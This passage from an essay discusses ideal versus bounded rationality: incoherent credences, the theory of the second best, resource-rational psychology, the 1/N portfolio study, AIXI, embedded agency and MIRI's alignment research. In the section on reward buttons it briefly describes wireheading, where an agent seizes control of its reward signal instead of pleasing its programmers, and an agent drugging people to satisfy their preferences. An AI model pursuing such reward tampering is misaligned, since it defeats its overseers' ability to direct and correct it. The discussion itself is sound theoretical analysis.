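| 0.70 | 0.30 | $0 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | $5 | 0.013 | 1.713 |

Someone who moves from the credences in the first row to those in the second or third becomes more accurate whatever the weather. She doesn't have to become fully coherent to gain accuracy, but the gain depends on how she changes her credences. The last row is also more coherent than the first, and it is far less accurate if the day stays dry.

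Adjusting her credences does not guarantee better individual decisions either. With a credence of 0.80 in rain, she would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. After lowering her credence to 0.70, she would refuse, and if it then rained, she would miss a profit of $25. Konek accepts Staffel's general strategy but thinks it needs a small change before it can show that the adjusted credences guide action better.

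Allowing for incoherence also creates a problem for the theory of learning, because the Bayesian rule for updating on evidence isn't defined for someone whose credences are incoherent to begin with. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) therefore extend one of the arguments for the rule to identify a property that an updating plan should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

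It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, note a lack of evidence that people's incoherence harms them. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows all their credences and will sell them any bet. Full coherence is out of reach for machines as well as humans. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* points out that no computable procedure can give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. A machine could at best approach such credences as it kept calculating.

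### Correcting one error at a time

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a general reason for caution about partial improvements. An optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. They showed that if one condition fails and nobody can restore it, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy and may make matters worse. For example, a monopolist keeps output low so that it can charge a high price. If its factories also pollute, a government that breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution will get cheaper goods and dirtier air, and people may be worse off overall.

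Two errors can also cancel out within one person's reasoning. Suppose a ticket has a 40% chance of winning $100, so it is worth $40 on average. A buyer who thinks it has a 50% chance of winning $80 overstates the chance and understates the prize, but still values the ticket correctly at 0.5 × $80 = $40.

Learning to judge only probabilities or only payoffs correctly makes her reasoning more like an ideal agent's but her decisions worse. If she learns to judge only probabilities correctly, she will value the ticket at 0.4 × $80 = $32 and turn it down at $36, when she should buy it. If she instead learns to judge only payoffs correctly, she will value it at 0.5 × $100 = $50 and buy it at $45, losing $5 on average.

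This does not contradict Staffel. The buyer's credences of 0.5 in winning and 0.5 in losing are coherent, so the guarantee about reducing incoherence doesn't apply to her. And that guarantee covers adjustments in which the credences move together in the right way, while the second best concerns correcting one fault when another remains.

How often the warning matters depends on how often people's errors offset each other. If the buyer overstated both the prize and the chance of winning, correcting either error would help. Unrelated errors don't tend to cancel. But a buyer who has traded tickets for years, adjusting her estimates after each loss, may well have arrived at accurate valuations from inaccurate estimates of the prize and the chance of winning. Anyone who tries to improve this buyer's reasoning by comparing it with the ideal one part at a time should also check how the changes affect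 her profits.

### Thinking as a cost

In psychology, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) have tried to build people's limits into the ideal itself. Their method, resource-rational analysis, starts by describing the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then specifies which procedures the mind could run and what each would cost in time and effort, works out which is best, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the fit is poor, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. The best procedure h is the one that maximises:

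E[value of the resulting decision, using h] − cost of using h

This is still expected utility maximisation, applied to ways of thinking as well as to actions. It replaces the unlimited agent with one that makes the best possible use of limited resources.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to explain why people's predictions can be close to ideal on average but not individually. In an earlier experiment, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to that of an ideal Bayesian who knew how long cakes really take. If each person had made the ideal calculation, the answers should have clustered around that figure. Instead, they were spread out much like real baking times, as if each person had thought of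 one or a few cakes and based their answer on those.

Another study found a similar pattern when people learned to sort items into two categories. The proportion who put an item in each category matched a Bayesian calculation that averaged over all possible sorting rules. But the individual answers of more than 100 people to seven test items suggested that each person had settled on one or a few rules.

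Vul and colleagues therefore suppose that people draw mental samples. A sample is one imagined case, and a person imagines each possibility as often as her evidence makes it probable. If one option wins 70% of the time, someone with perfect knowledge of the odds will always choose it and win 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single case will choose the better option 70% of the time and the worse one 30% of the time, so she wins:

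0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If she imagines three cases and follows the majority, she will choose the better option 78.4% of the time and win 61% of the time. The first case raises her chance of winning by eight percentage points over a blind guess, and the next two together add only about three.

Whether more samples are worth having depends on how long they take. Suppose that each sample takes one second, that she earns a point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and that she can go on making decisions of this kind for an hour. Her score depends on how long it takes to carry out each choice once she has made it:

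| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Points per hour if acting takes 2 seconds | If acting takes 10 seconds | If acting takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 900 | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 696 | 190 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 442 | 170 | 21.4 |
| 7 | 65% | 260 | 138 | 21.9 |

When acting is quick, she does best to guess and move on. When acting takes ten seconds, one sample is best, and when it takes 100 seconds, seven are. Vul and colleagues average over all possible odds, not just 70%. They find that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They also tried policies that stop early when the first samples agree, and these needed similarly few samples.

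The calculation shows that hasty decisions can be good policy, and it explains how a crowd can look more Bayesian than any of its members. But it assumes that people can draw samples in the right proportions, which may be most of the difficulty. Vul and colleagues note that six variables can be causally connected in over three million ways. Someone sampling from these in proportion to their probability would need some way to tell which were probable. Vul and colleagues also report that the psychologist Michael Mozer and his colleagues regard an account on which people use only two samples as a different theory from the Bayesian one, not an approximation to it.

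Another problem is who chooses the number of samples. A person deciding how much to save could first decide how to decide, and before that how to choose a method of deciding. Thorstad calls this the regress problem. The researchers worked out the best number of samples at their leisure, but someone who did so before every choice would lose more time than she saved. She would instead have to follow a habit that happened to suit her circumstances, and the theory would then need to explain how she acquired it.

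Resource-rational analysis has been most interesting where it suggests that a supposed error may be rational. People tend to recall extreme events too easily and give them too much weight, which psychologists call availability bias. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this may be a rational use of limited time. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, someone who imagines five cases in proportion to their probability will miss it about 95% of the time. It may be better for her to think of disasters too often than to leave them out of nearly all her decisions.

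### Simple rules and the portfolio study

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues go further in defending heuristics, arguing that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even when thinking takes no time or effort. A rule with few adjustable parts is less likely to overfit, which means fitting accidents in the data it learned from and then predicting badly. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) studied three families of heuristics: using one piece of information, considering several in order of importance, and counting them all equally. They found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress in learning such rules.

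The school's most famous evidence comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide her money if she cares only about a portfolio's average return and how much that return varies. His solution requires knowing each asset's true average return, how much that return varies and how closely the assets' returns move together. The simplest alternative, the 1/N rule, is to put an equal share in each of the N available assets.

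DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimising models, including Markowitz's and several designed to cope with estimation errors. They used seven sets of real returns and tested each model on data from after the period used to fit it. They measured return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

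The trouble was that the estimates were imprecise. If an asset's return typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, ten years of data leave its average return uncertain by about 20/√10, or 6.3 percentage points, which is almost as large as a typical return. Reducing this uncertainty to one percentage point would take 400 years of data. Investors usually have 60 or 120 months of data, but DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

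Optimising also magnifies small mistakes. *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of the study, gives an example with two assets that both return 8% on average, vary by 20% and move almost exactly together (a correlation of 0.99). The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money in it and −535% in the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first. The formula uses the estimated difference of one percentage point as if it were correct, just as a shallow chess search does with its evaluation of a position.

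The draft also describes the conditions under which the optimisers should win: a long run of data, few assets, and a best portfolio that is much better than an equal one. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N as a benchmark and don't recommend it as a strategy. Gigerenzer's popular version of the result, that investors would need about five hundred years of data, matches the figure for 50 assets. Collins finds in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the story is less clear-cut when you follow the research behind it.

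The tests divided money among ready-made portfolios of stocks. According to the investment website Hedge Fund Alpha, DeMiguel and colleagues acknowledged that this favours the equal rule, because each portfolio is already diversified and ignoring the differences between them loses less. Other economists have since proposed optimising rules that they say do better. Li was concerned that a handful of datasets could mislead, and retested 13 such rules across many. So the study is good evidence that optimisation can fail with realistic amounts of data, but it does not establish that equal division is generally best.

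In about the fourth century, a rabbi quoted in the Talmud advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Investors therefore had a workable rule some 1,500 years before anyone derived the ideal one. But the ideal theory made it possible to explain when the old rule works. DeMiguel and colleagues used it to calculate how much data an optimiser would need to outperform the rule.

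### Which ideal?

Defenders of resource rationality can accept most of Gigerenzer's evidence, because on their view a heuristic is what an optimiser would choose for a mind with limited resources. In 2017 Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths had a computer search for the ways of making risky choices that best balance the quality of the choice against the amount of thinking required. The search found several heuristics that psychologists already knew, along with the conditions in which people use them, and some new ones.

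But the portfolio result comes mainly from treating an uncertain world as a small one in which the probabilities are known, rather than from limited thinking. Even a computer with unlimited power would get the same bad portfolio from Markowitz's equations if it used the same bad estimates. A Bayesian can reply that an ideal agent would allow for its uncertainty about the returns, and would divide its money equally if it had no reason to expect any asset to differ from the others. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but some of the 14 models were Bayesian attempts to make this allowance, and they didn't consistently beat 1/N either. An investor also needs a good prior, which Bayesian theory doesn't supply.

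This freedom to choose the assumptions makes it hard to test the claim that people approximate an ideal. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and people choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the vowel and the even number, which is a logical error because only the vowel and the odd number could disprove the rule. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explained this choice as a good way of seeking information, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If a few guests at a large wedding ate the oysters, for example, someone who suspects the oysters made people sick learns more by asking a sick guest what he ate than by asking one of the many healthy guests.

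The explanation is plausible, but it comes from changing the ideal after seeing the behaviour. With enough freedom to set the goal, the prior and the time and effort that thinking takes, a researcher could probably make almost any behaviour look optimal. Resource-rational analysis is more convincing when the researcher fixes these in advance or measures them separately, and then predicts something new. For instance, Vul and colleagues' account could pass such a test if people took more samples when acting takes longer.

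Even a successful prediction would not settle what is going on in the mind. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, imagines a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an noodles, and begins to lean towards the Xi'an noodles. One theory is that she has a fixed ranking of the dishes but can only sample it imperfectly. Seeing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat a similar dish gives her some evidence that she values them highly. A rival theory uses the same mathematics but has no fixed ranking. On this theory, her preferences are her tendencies to produce one sample or another, and they change with the menu.

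The first theory treats the diner as a rational agent with poor access to her own values, while the second treats her preferences themselves as inconsistent. Aronowitz constructs the two theories to predict exactly the same choices, so a good fit to the diner's orders cannot show whether she has a stable scale of value.

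## AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

A psychologist who compares people with an ideal reasoner can choose the reasoner's prior and goal after seeing what people do. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, that seems to remove most of this freedom. It starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, though he accepts that no computer could run it.

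### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI makes its predictions by a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A predictor reads a string of bits and gives a probability for the next one. Its hypotheses are all the programs for some universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for every bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

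M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, for all programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose the string so far is 0101 and, for simplicity, only two programs produce it. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever, so its weight is 1/32. The other is 8 bits long and outputs 0101 and then only 1s, so its weight is 1/256. The predictor gives the next bit an 8/9 chance of being 0. If it is 0, the predictor discards the longer program, as in any Bayesian update.

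The method learns quickly if some program generates the data. Suppose that program is N bits long and the predictor always guesses the more likely bit. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2<sup>−N</sup>, so the predictor makes at most N mistakes, however long the string.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for environments that involve chance. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment's true probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over all time, is at most:

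(ln 2)/2 × K

For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the length of 125 characters of text, the limit is about 347. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with an error at least that large is at most about 34,700.

The length K depends on which universal machine is used. A program for one machine will run on another if an interpreter translates it, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length to K. If that is 100 bits, the limit rises from 347 to at most 381. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the limit as large as you like, and a large enough limit is useless for a string of ordinary length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the hope that this prior might solve the problem of induction with the usual Bayesian view that any inference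 is justified only relative to a prior and that no prior is universal.

### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step k the agent takes an action a<sub>k</sub> and receives an observation o<sub>k</sub> and a reward r<sub>k</sub>, and this continues until a final step m. The hypotheses are now programs q that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula for the agent's next action, written here with the quantity that varies in brackets after each max and Σ:

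a<sub>k</sub> = arg max(a<sub>k</sub>) Σ(o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>) … max(a<sub>m</sub>) Σ(o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>) [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ(q) 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

It is easiest to read from right to left:

| Part of the formula | What it does |
|---|---|
| Σ(q) 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> | Adds the weights of all programs that would output exactly this history of observations and rewards in response to these actions. A program that disagrees with the past contributes nothing. |
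| [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] | Adds the rewards from now until the end. |
| Σ(o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>) | Adds the results for every observation and reward that might come at that step, so that likelier ones count for more. |
| max(a<sub>m</sub>) | Assumes that the agent will take the best action at that step, given what it has seen by then. |
| arg max(a<sub>k</sub>) | Picks the action with the highest total now. |

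The calculation resembles Shannon's search of the chess tree, except that it takes a weighted sum over what the environment might do instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

AIXI explores without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose it can pull one of two levers. The left lever always gives 0.3 points. The right lever always gives nothing according to programs with 80% of the remaining weight, and always gives 1 point according to the other 20%. With one pull left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because 0.3 is more than the right lever's expected 0.2. With ten pulls left, pulling the left lever every time earns 3 points. Trying the right lever first earns 10 points if it gives 1 point per pull, and 2.7 if it gives nothing and AIXI uses the nine remaining pulls on the left lever. The weighted average is 4.16, so AIXI tries the right lever first.

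AIXI depends on four idealisations. First, it has unlimited computation. Second, its environment is simpler than AIXI itself, because a program can generate the environment but not AIXI. Third, only actions, observations and rewards cross the boundary between AIXI and its environment. Fourth, the reward comes from outside, so AIXI does not have to define it. Researchers have tried to replace each idealisation with a more realistic assumption.

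### Limits on computation

Unlike Shannon's chess machine, AIXI could not finish its search even in principle. To calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, a computer would have to know whether each program will eventually output another bit or run forever without doing so, and no procedure can determine this for every program.

Because no computer can run AIXI, Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, described a restricted version that one could run. It considers only programs up to a length l and a time limit t, and he says it is superior to any other agent within those limits. Its running time is of the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>. For programs of 100 bits, this is about 10<sup>30</sup> times the time limit t, so running even the restricted version is impractical, like searching the whole chess tree.

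Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that needed far less computation, described in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). They replaced Solomonoff's prior with context tree weighting, which averages over many ways of predicting the next bit from the most recent ones, and the full calculation of future rewards with a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that AlphaZero later used for chess. They tested the agent on small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. Starting without knowledge of the rules, the agent learned to play the simpler games well. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

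*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, says that the approximation largely preserves AIXI's generality. This seems too strong. Context tree weighting can learn any pattern in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of recent bits. A short program could generate a sequence in which the next bit depends on whether the number of 1s so far is prime, but context tree weighting cannot fully learn it. The plan for combining the agent's two main parts came from AIXI, but the parts themselves came from other work. Context tree weighting dates from 1995, before AIXI, and other researchers published the search method in 2006.

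Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to get closer to Solomonoff's prior by training neural networks on the output of random programs. They used programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network that did this perfectly would match a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limits on program length and running time. In principle, a series of larger networks could approach the ideal as researchers relax those limits in stages.

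Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for such data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose estimate based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks did better than this estimate, and larger ones generally did best. The researchers also trained networks on a simpler kind of random sequence, for which the ideal predictions are known, and the largest transformer matched them almost exactly. But transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as those in their training. Training on random programs also improved accuracy only slightly on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of the ideal.

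A predictor that only comes close to Solomonoff's may not keep its guarantee. Trained networks generally only approximate the ideal predictor, according to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which covers the question of how far its guarantees still hold for them. They might not hold because a small average error allows a large error in an environment with little weight. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If a network's extra error is only 0.001 when averaged over all environments by weight, its extra error in that one environment could be over 1,000.

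This is a worst case, and a trained network may do much better in the environments people care about. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how to predict sequences efficiently, assuming it is feasible to estimate the length of the shortest program that produces given data within a time limit. That is a strong assumption, because if it held in general, attackers could break most modern encryption.

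### The choice of machine

Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors in prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their main example is a "dogmatic prior". In the two-lever case, suppose a very short program on the universal machine describes a world where everything is normal as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but if it ever pulls the right one, it never gets any reward again. Suppose also that this program has 90% of the weight and the earlier programs share the other 10%. With ten pulls remaining, trying the right lever is worth only 0.1 × 4.16, or about 0.42 points, compared with 3 for staying with the left. The agent therefore always pulls the left lever, and it never finds out that it is wrong, because the short program predicts the results of pulling that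 lever exactly as well as the others do.

Leike and Hutter show that a machine like this exists for any behaviour that a program can produce. With such a machine, AIXI sticks to the behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it. If the task is to guess bits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI guess only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Solomonoff's predictor cannot get stuck this way because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

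This undermines most of the senses in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. If it uses another, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is an environment in which the agent earns more reward than the rival.

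A defender of AIXI can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they emulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of reference machine is also arbitrary.

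Extra exploration helps more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that eventually does about as well as possible, on average over time, whichever machine it uses, but it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by getting stuck in a trap, since an agent that can no longer affect its rewards is doing as well as it can. Bayesian agents avoid the problem if they look far enough ahead and consider only suitably simple environments where they can recover from any mistake. This is a substantial restriction, because many real-world mistakes are permanent.

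### Damage, drugs and reward buttons

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. AIXI's formula has the same structure, because every program q takes the actions as input and none produces them.

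Suppose a robot controlled by AIXI can take a short cut past a strong magnet. The short cut is worth one extra point, but the magnet would scramble the robot's memory, after which it would act at random and earn 5 points instead of 10. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing the best actions after passing the magnet. It expects 11 points from the short cut and 10 from going around the magnet, so it takes the short cut and gets 6.

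Some of AIXI's hypotheses come close to describing the damage. A program can represent a world in which the robot's commands have no effect after it passes the magnet, or one in which observations stop, which Leike and Hutter mention as a possible way to model death. But in each case the agent itself remains intact, and no hypothesis represents a world that changes how AIXI chooses, the way a drug can change how a person chooses.

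The reward has a similar problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. An agent that wants the button pressed would do better to take control of the button than to please the programmers. AI researchers call this wireheading. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge predicted futures by a utility function they already have, instead of relying on a reward. Such an agent rejects a plan to tamper with its utility function if its present function gives the results a low score. But someone has to specify the function, which is difficult. For example, an agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences might do it by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

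### Embedded agency

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe problems that arise because such an agent differs from AIXI in four ways: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its world, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

One problem for embedded agents concerns choice. An agent that wants as much money as possible has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. AIXI would have no trouble, but an embedded agent may know its own program and so be able to prove what it will do. If it is going to take the $5, the statement "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including "I get nothing". Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time,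 it finds a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and it takes the $5 because of that proof. The reasoning is circular but logically valid, and more thought doesn't correct it.

A Bayesian agent learns by eliminating false hypotheses, but an agent smaller than its world cannot hold even one complete and detailed true hypothesis. A Bayesian agent whose prior omits the truth still predicts nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses. But its probabilities may oscillate forever, and the known guarantees for AIXI's actions no longer apply.

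Demski and Garrabrant also ask how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor or its own future self, a question that leads to the theory of self-modifying agents. Their last group of problems concerns an agent's own parts. An agent that searches through a rich enough set of plans or programs may come across some that pursue goals of their own.

They don't fault AIXI for being impossible to run. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who studies an impractical procedure to understand something that also matters for practical ones. They think AIXI helps with the part of an agent's work that resembles Bayesian updating. Their objection is that embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind", which a better approximation of AIXI would not solve.

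### Putting the agent into its world

The simplest repair is to have the predictor treat the agent's own actions as more bits to predict. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail to learn a trivial environment in which the reward always equals the last action. The failure occurs only for certain sequences of actions that no program could produce, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. If the predictor rescales its probabilities so that they sum to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment, though learning may be slow. For deterministic patterns, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report an upper bound on the total error that grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. They prove a much tighter bound for patterns that a program can compute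 within a fixed time limit.

A more ambitious repair uses reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Two agents that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. Some of these questions have no consistent definite answer, so the oracle answers them at random, with probabilities that make its answers consistent. For example, in a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, any definite prediction gives one player a reason to do something else. With the oracle's random answers, each player shows heads half the time and neither has a reason to change.

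With such an oracle, a version of AIXI belongs to the same class as the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. They see this as a better route to a practical approximation than anyone has shown for AIXI. With Jan Leike and Taylor, they extended the approach in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) to agents with consistent beliefs about their own behaviour. They still consider the assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves open how the agent would handle improving itself.

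*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Each of its agents has beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the agent always gives the true universe some probability, which is hard when that universe contains other agents making predictions about the first one.

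The change affects what the agent does as well as what it believes. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But an embedded agent may be 90% sure that its copy will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

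This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about its copy, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists object that the choice does not affect the copy and so gives no reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world should take its similarity to other agents into account. They prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes an agent's behaviour informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. Causal theorists can accept this proof, which concerns only what such an agent believes, and still deny that the agent should choose as evidential decision theory recommends.

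*From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that Meulemans and colleagues have addressed AIXI's inability to consider either itself as part of its environment or other agents like itself. That is a fair description of which universes their ideal agent can consider. But the agent still has unlimited computation, and its hypotheses include every computable universe, so it is not smaller than its world in the sense that troubled Demski and Garrabrant. The choice of machine probably also remains a problem, because Leike and Hutter's results apply generally to Bayesian agents that learn from reward.

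*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* starts from the agent's limits instead. It represents an agent as a small machine inside a universal computer that also runs its environment. Being inside that computer constrains the agent however much capacity it has, so it has to keep adapting and never settles on a final solution. This is closer to a real machine's situation, and it does not require scaling down AIXI first.

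### Small corrections and changed problems

Of the things AIXI leaves out, limits on computation are most like the planets that Newton left out at first. Researchers can relax these limits in stages, by allowing longer programs, longer running times or larger networks, and the series ends in Solomonoff's predictor. But Newton's successors could usually estimate how much they were neglecting, whereas nobody can say how far a given network is from the ideal, and a small average error can hide a large one in a particular environment. The Moon's apogee is a better comparison than Jupiter's orbit, because the terms neglected in calculating its motion turned out to be as large as the first one. The choice of universal machine is a small correction for a predictor with plenty of data, provided that the machine is a reasonable one, but it can determine everything an agent does.

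Assuming the boundary and the outside reward is harmless in some settings, such as chess, where nothing on the board can alter the program that is playing and the program can affect the result only by its moves. In other settings, these assumptions change which answer is right, as they did for the robot near the magnet and, if the evidential argument is sound, for the two copies.

There is also reason to expect these two idealisations to become less accurate as machines improve. A frictionless rink is a useful ideal because smoother ice is more like it in every respect that matters. An agent with more computing power may predict more like AIXI, but it also has more ways to reach its own hardware and the source of its reward, so its situation is less like AIXI's.

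## A research programme that began with ideal agents

Demski and Garrabrant, who described what AIXI leaves out, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit. Its researchers wanted to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system that is more intelligent than people to pursue the goals its designers intend. From 2013 they concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of ideal agents, while many other AI researchers were training neural networks. They explained why they chose to study ideal agents first, and their leaders have since judged the results in public, so we can compare the policy with its outcome.

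### The rocket dialogue

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, defended the choice in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no theory of gravity. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (which shares MIRI's initials), worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon would not get there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso thinks engineers will manage by adding fins and letting the pilot steer.

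Beth's colleagues are working on something much simpler. They imagine a perfectly round Earth with no air, and ask how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle the Earth without ever landing. Newton's theory gives the answer in one line. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over a distance of 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore never gets any closer to the ground:

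v = √(gR) = √(9.81 × 6,371,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Beth uses cannons because people have been aiming them for centuries and the mathematics already exists, though she knows nobody will fire a real rocket from one. She also thinks anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that her colleagues can't solve it.

Beth adds that exact problems let people correct each other. If she tells a designer with a large flowchart of gears and rudders that his rocket might miss the Moon, he can always answer that it won't. But she can show him where an ideal cannonball would land. She doesn't expect a theorem to guarantee success, but she thinks a rocket that would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum might reach it in reality with some steering jets.

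The analogy is persuasive partly because readers know that Newton's theory exists and that it carries over so well from cannonballs to spacecraft. Earth's escape speed, about 11.2 kilometres a second, is only √2 times the speed in the formula. Beth admits that nobody can tell in advance which questions will matter. But the dialogue cannot show that an equally simple theory of agents exists, which is what MIRI's critics doubted.

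Her claim that failing at the simple problem is alarming also needs qualifying, because people threw and caught balls long before they could calculate a parabola. Such a failure is more worrying when trial and error is too dangerous, as MIRI believed it would be with machines more intelligent than people.

### Trusting a successor

Beth's colleagues call their cannonball problem "tiling positions" because the ball keeps returning to the same place, like a repeated pattern of tiles. The name alludes to a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. An AI system might write its own replacement, which might write another, and so on. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the discussion website LessWrong, describes the problem as how the original could trust all these later agents to keep goals similar to its own.

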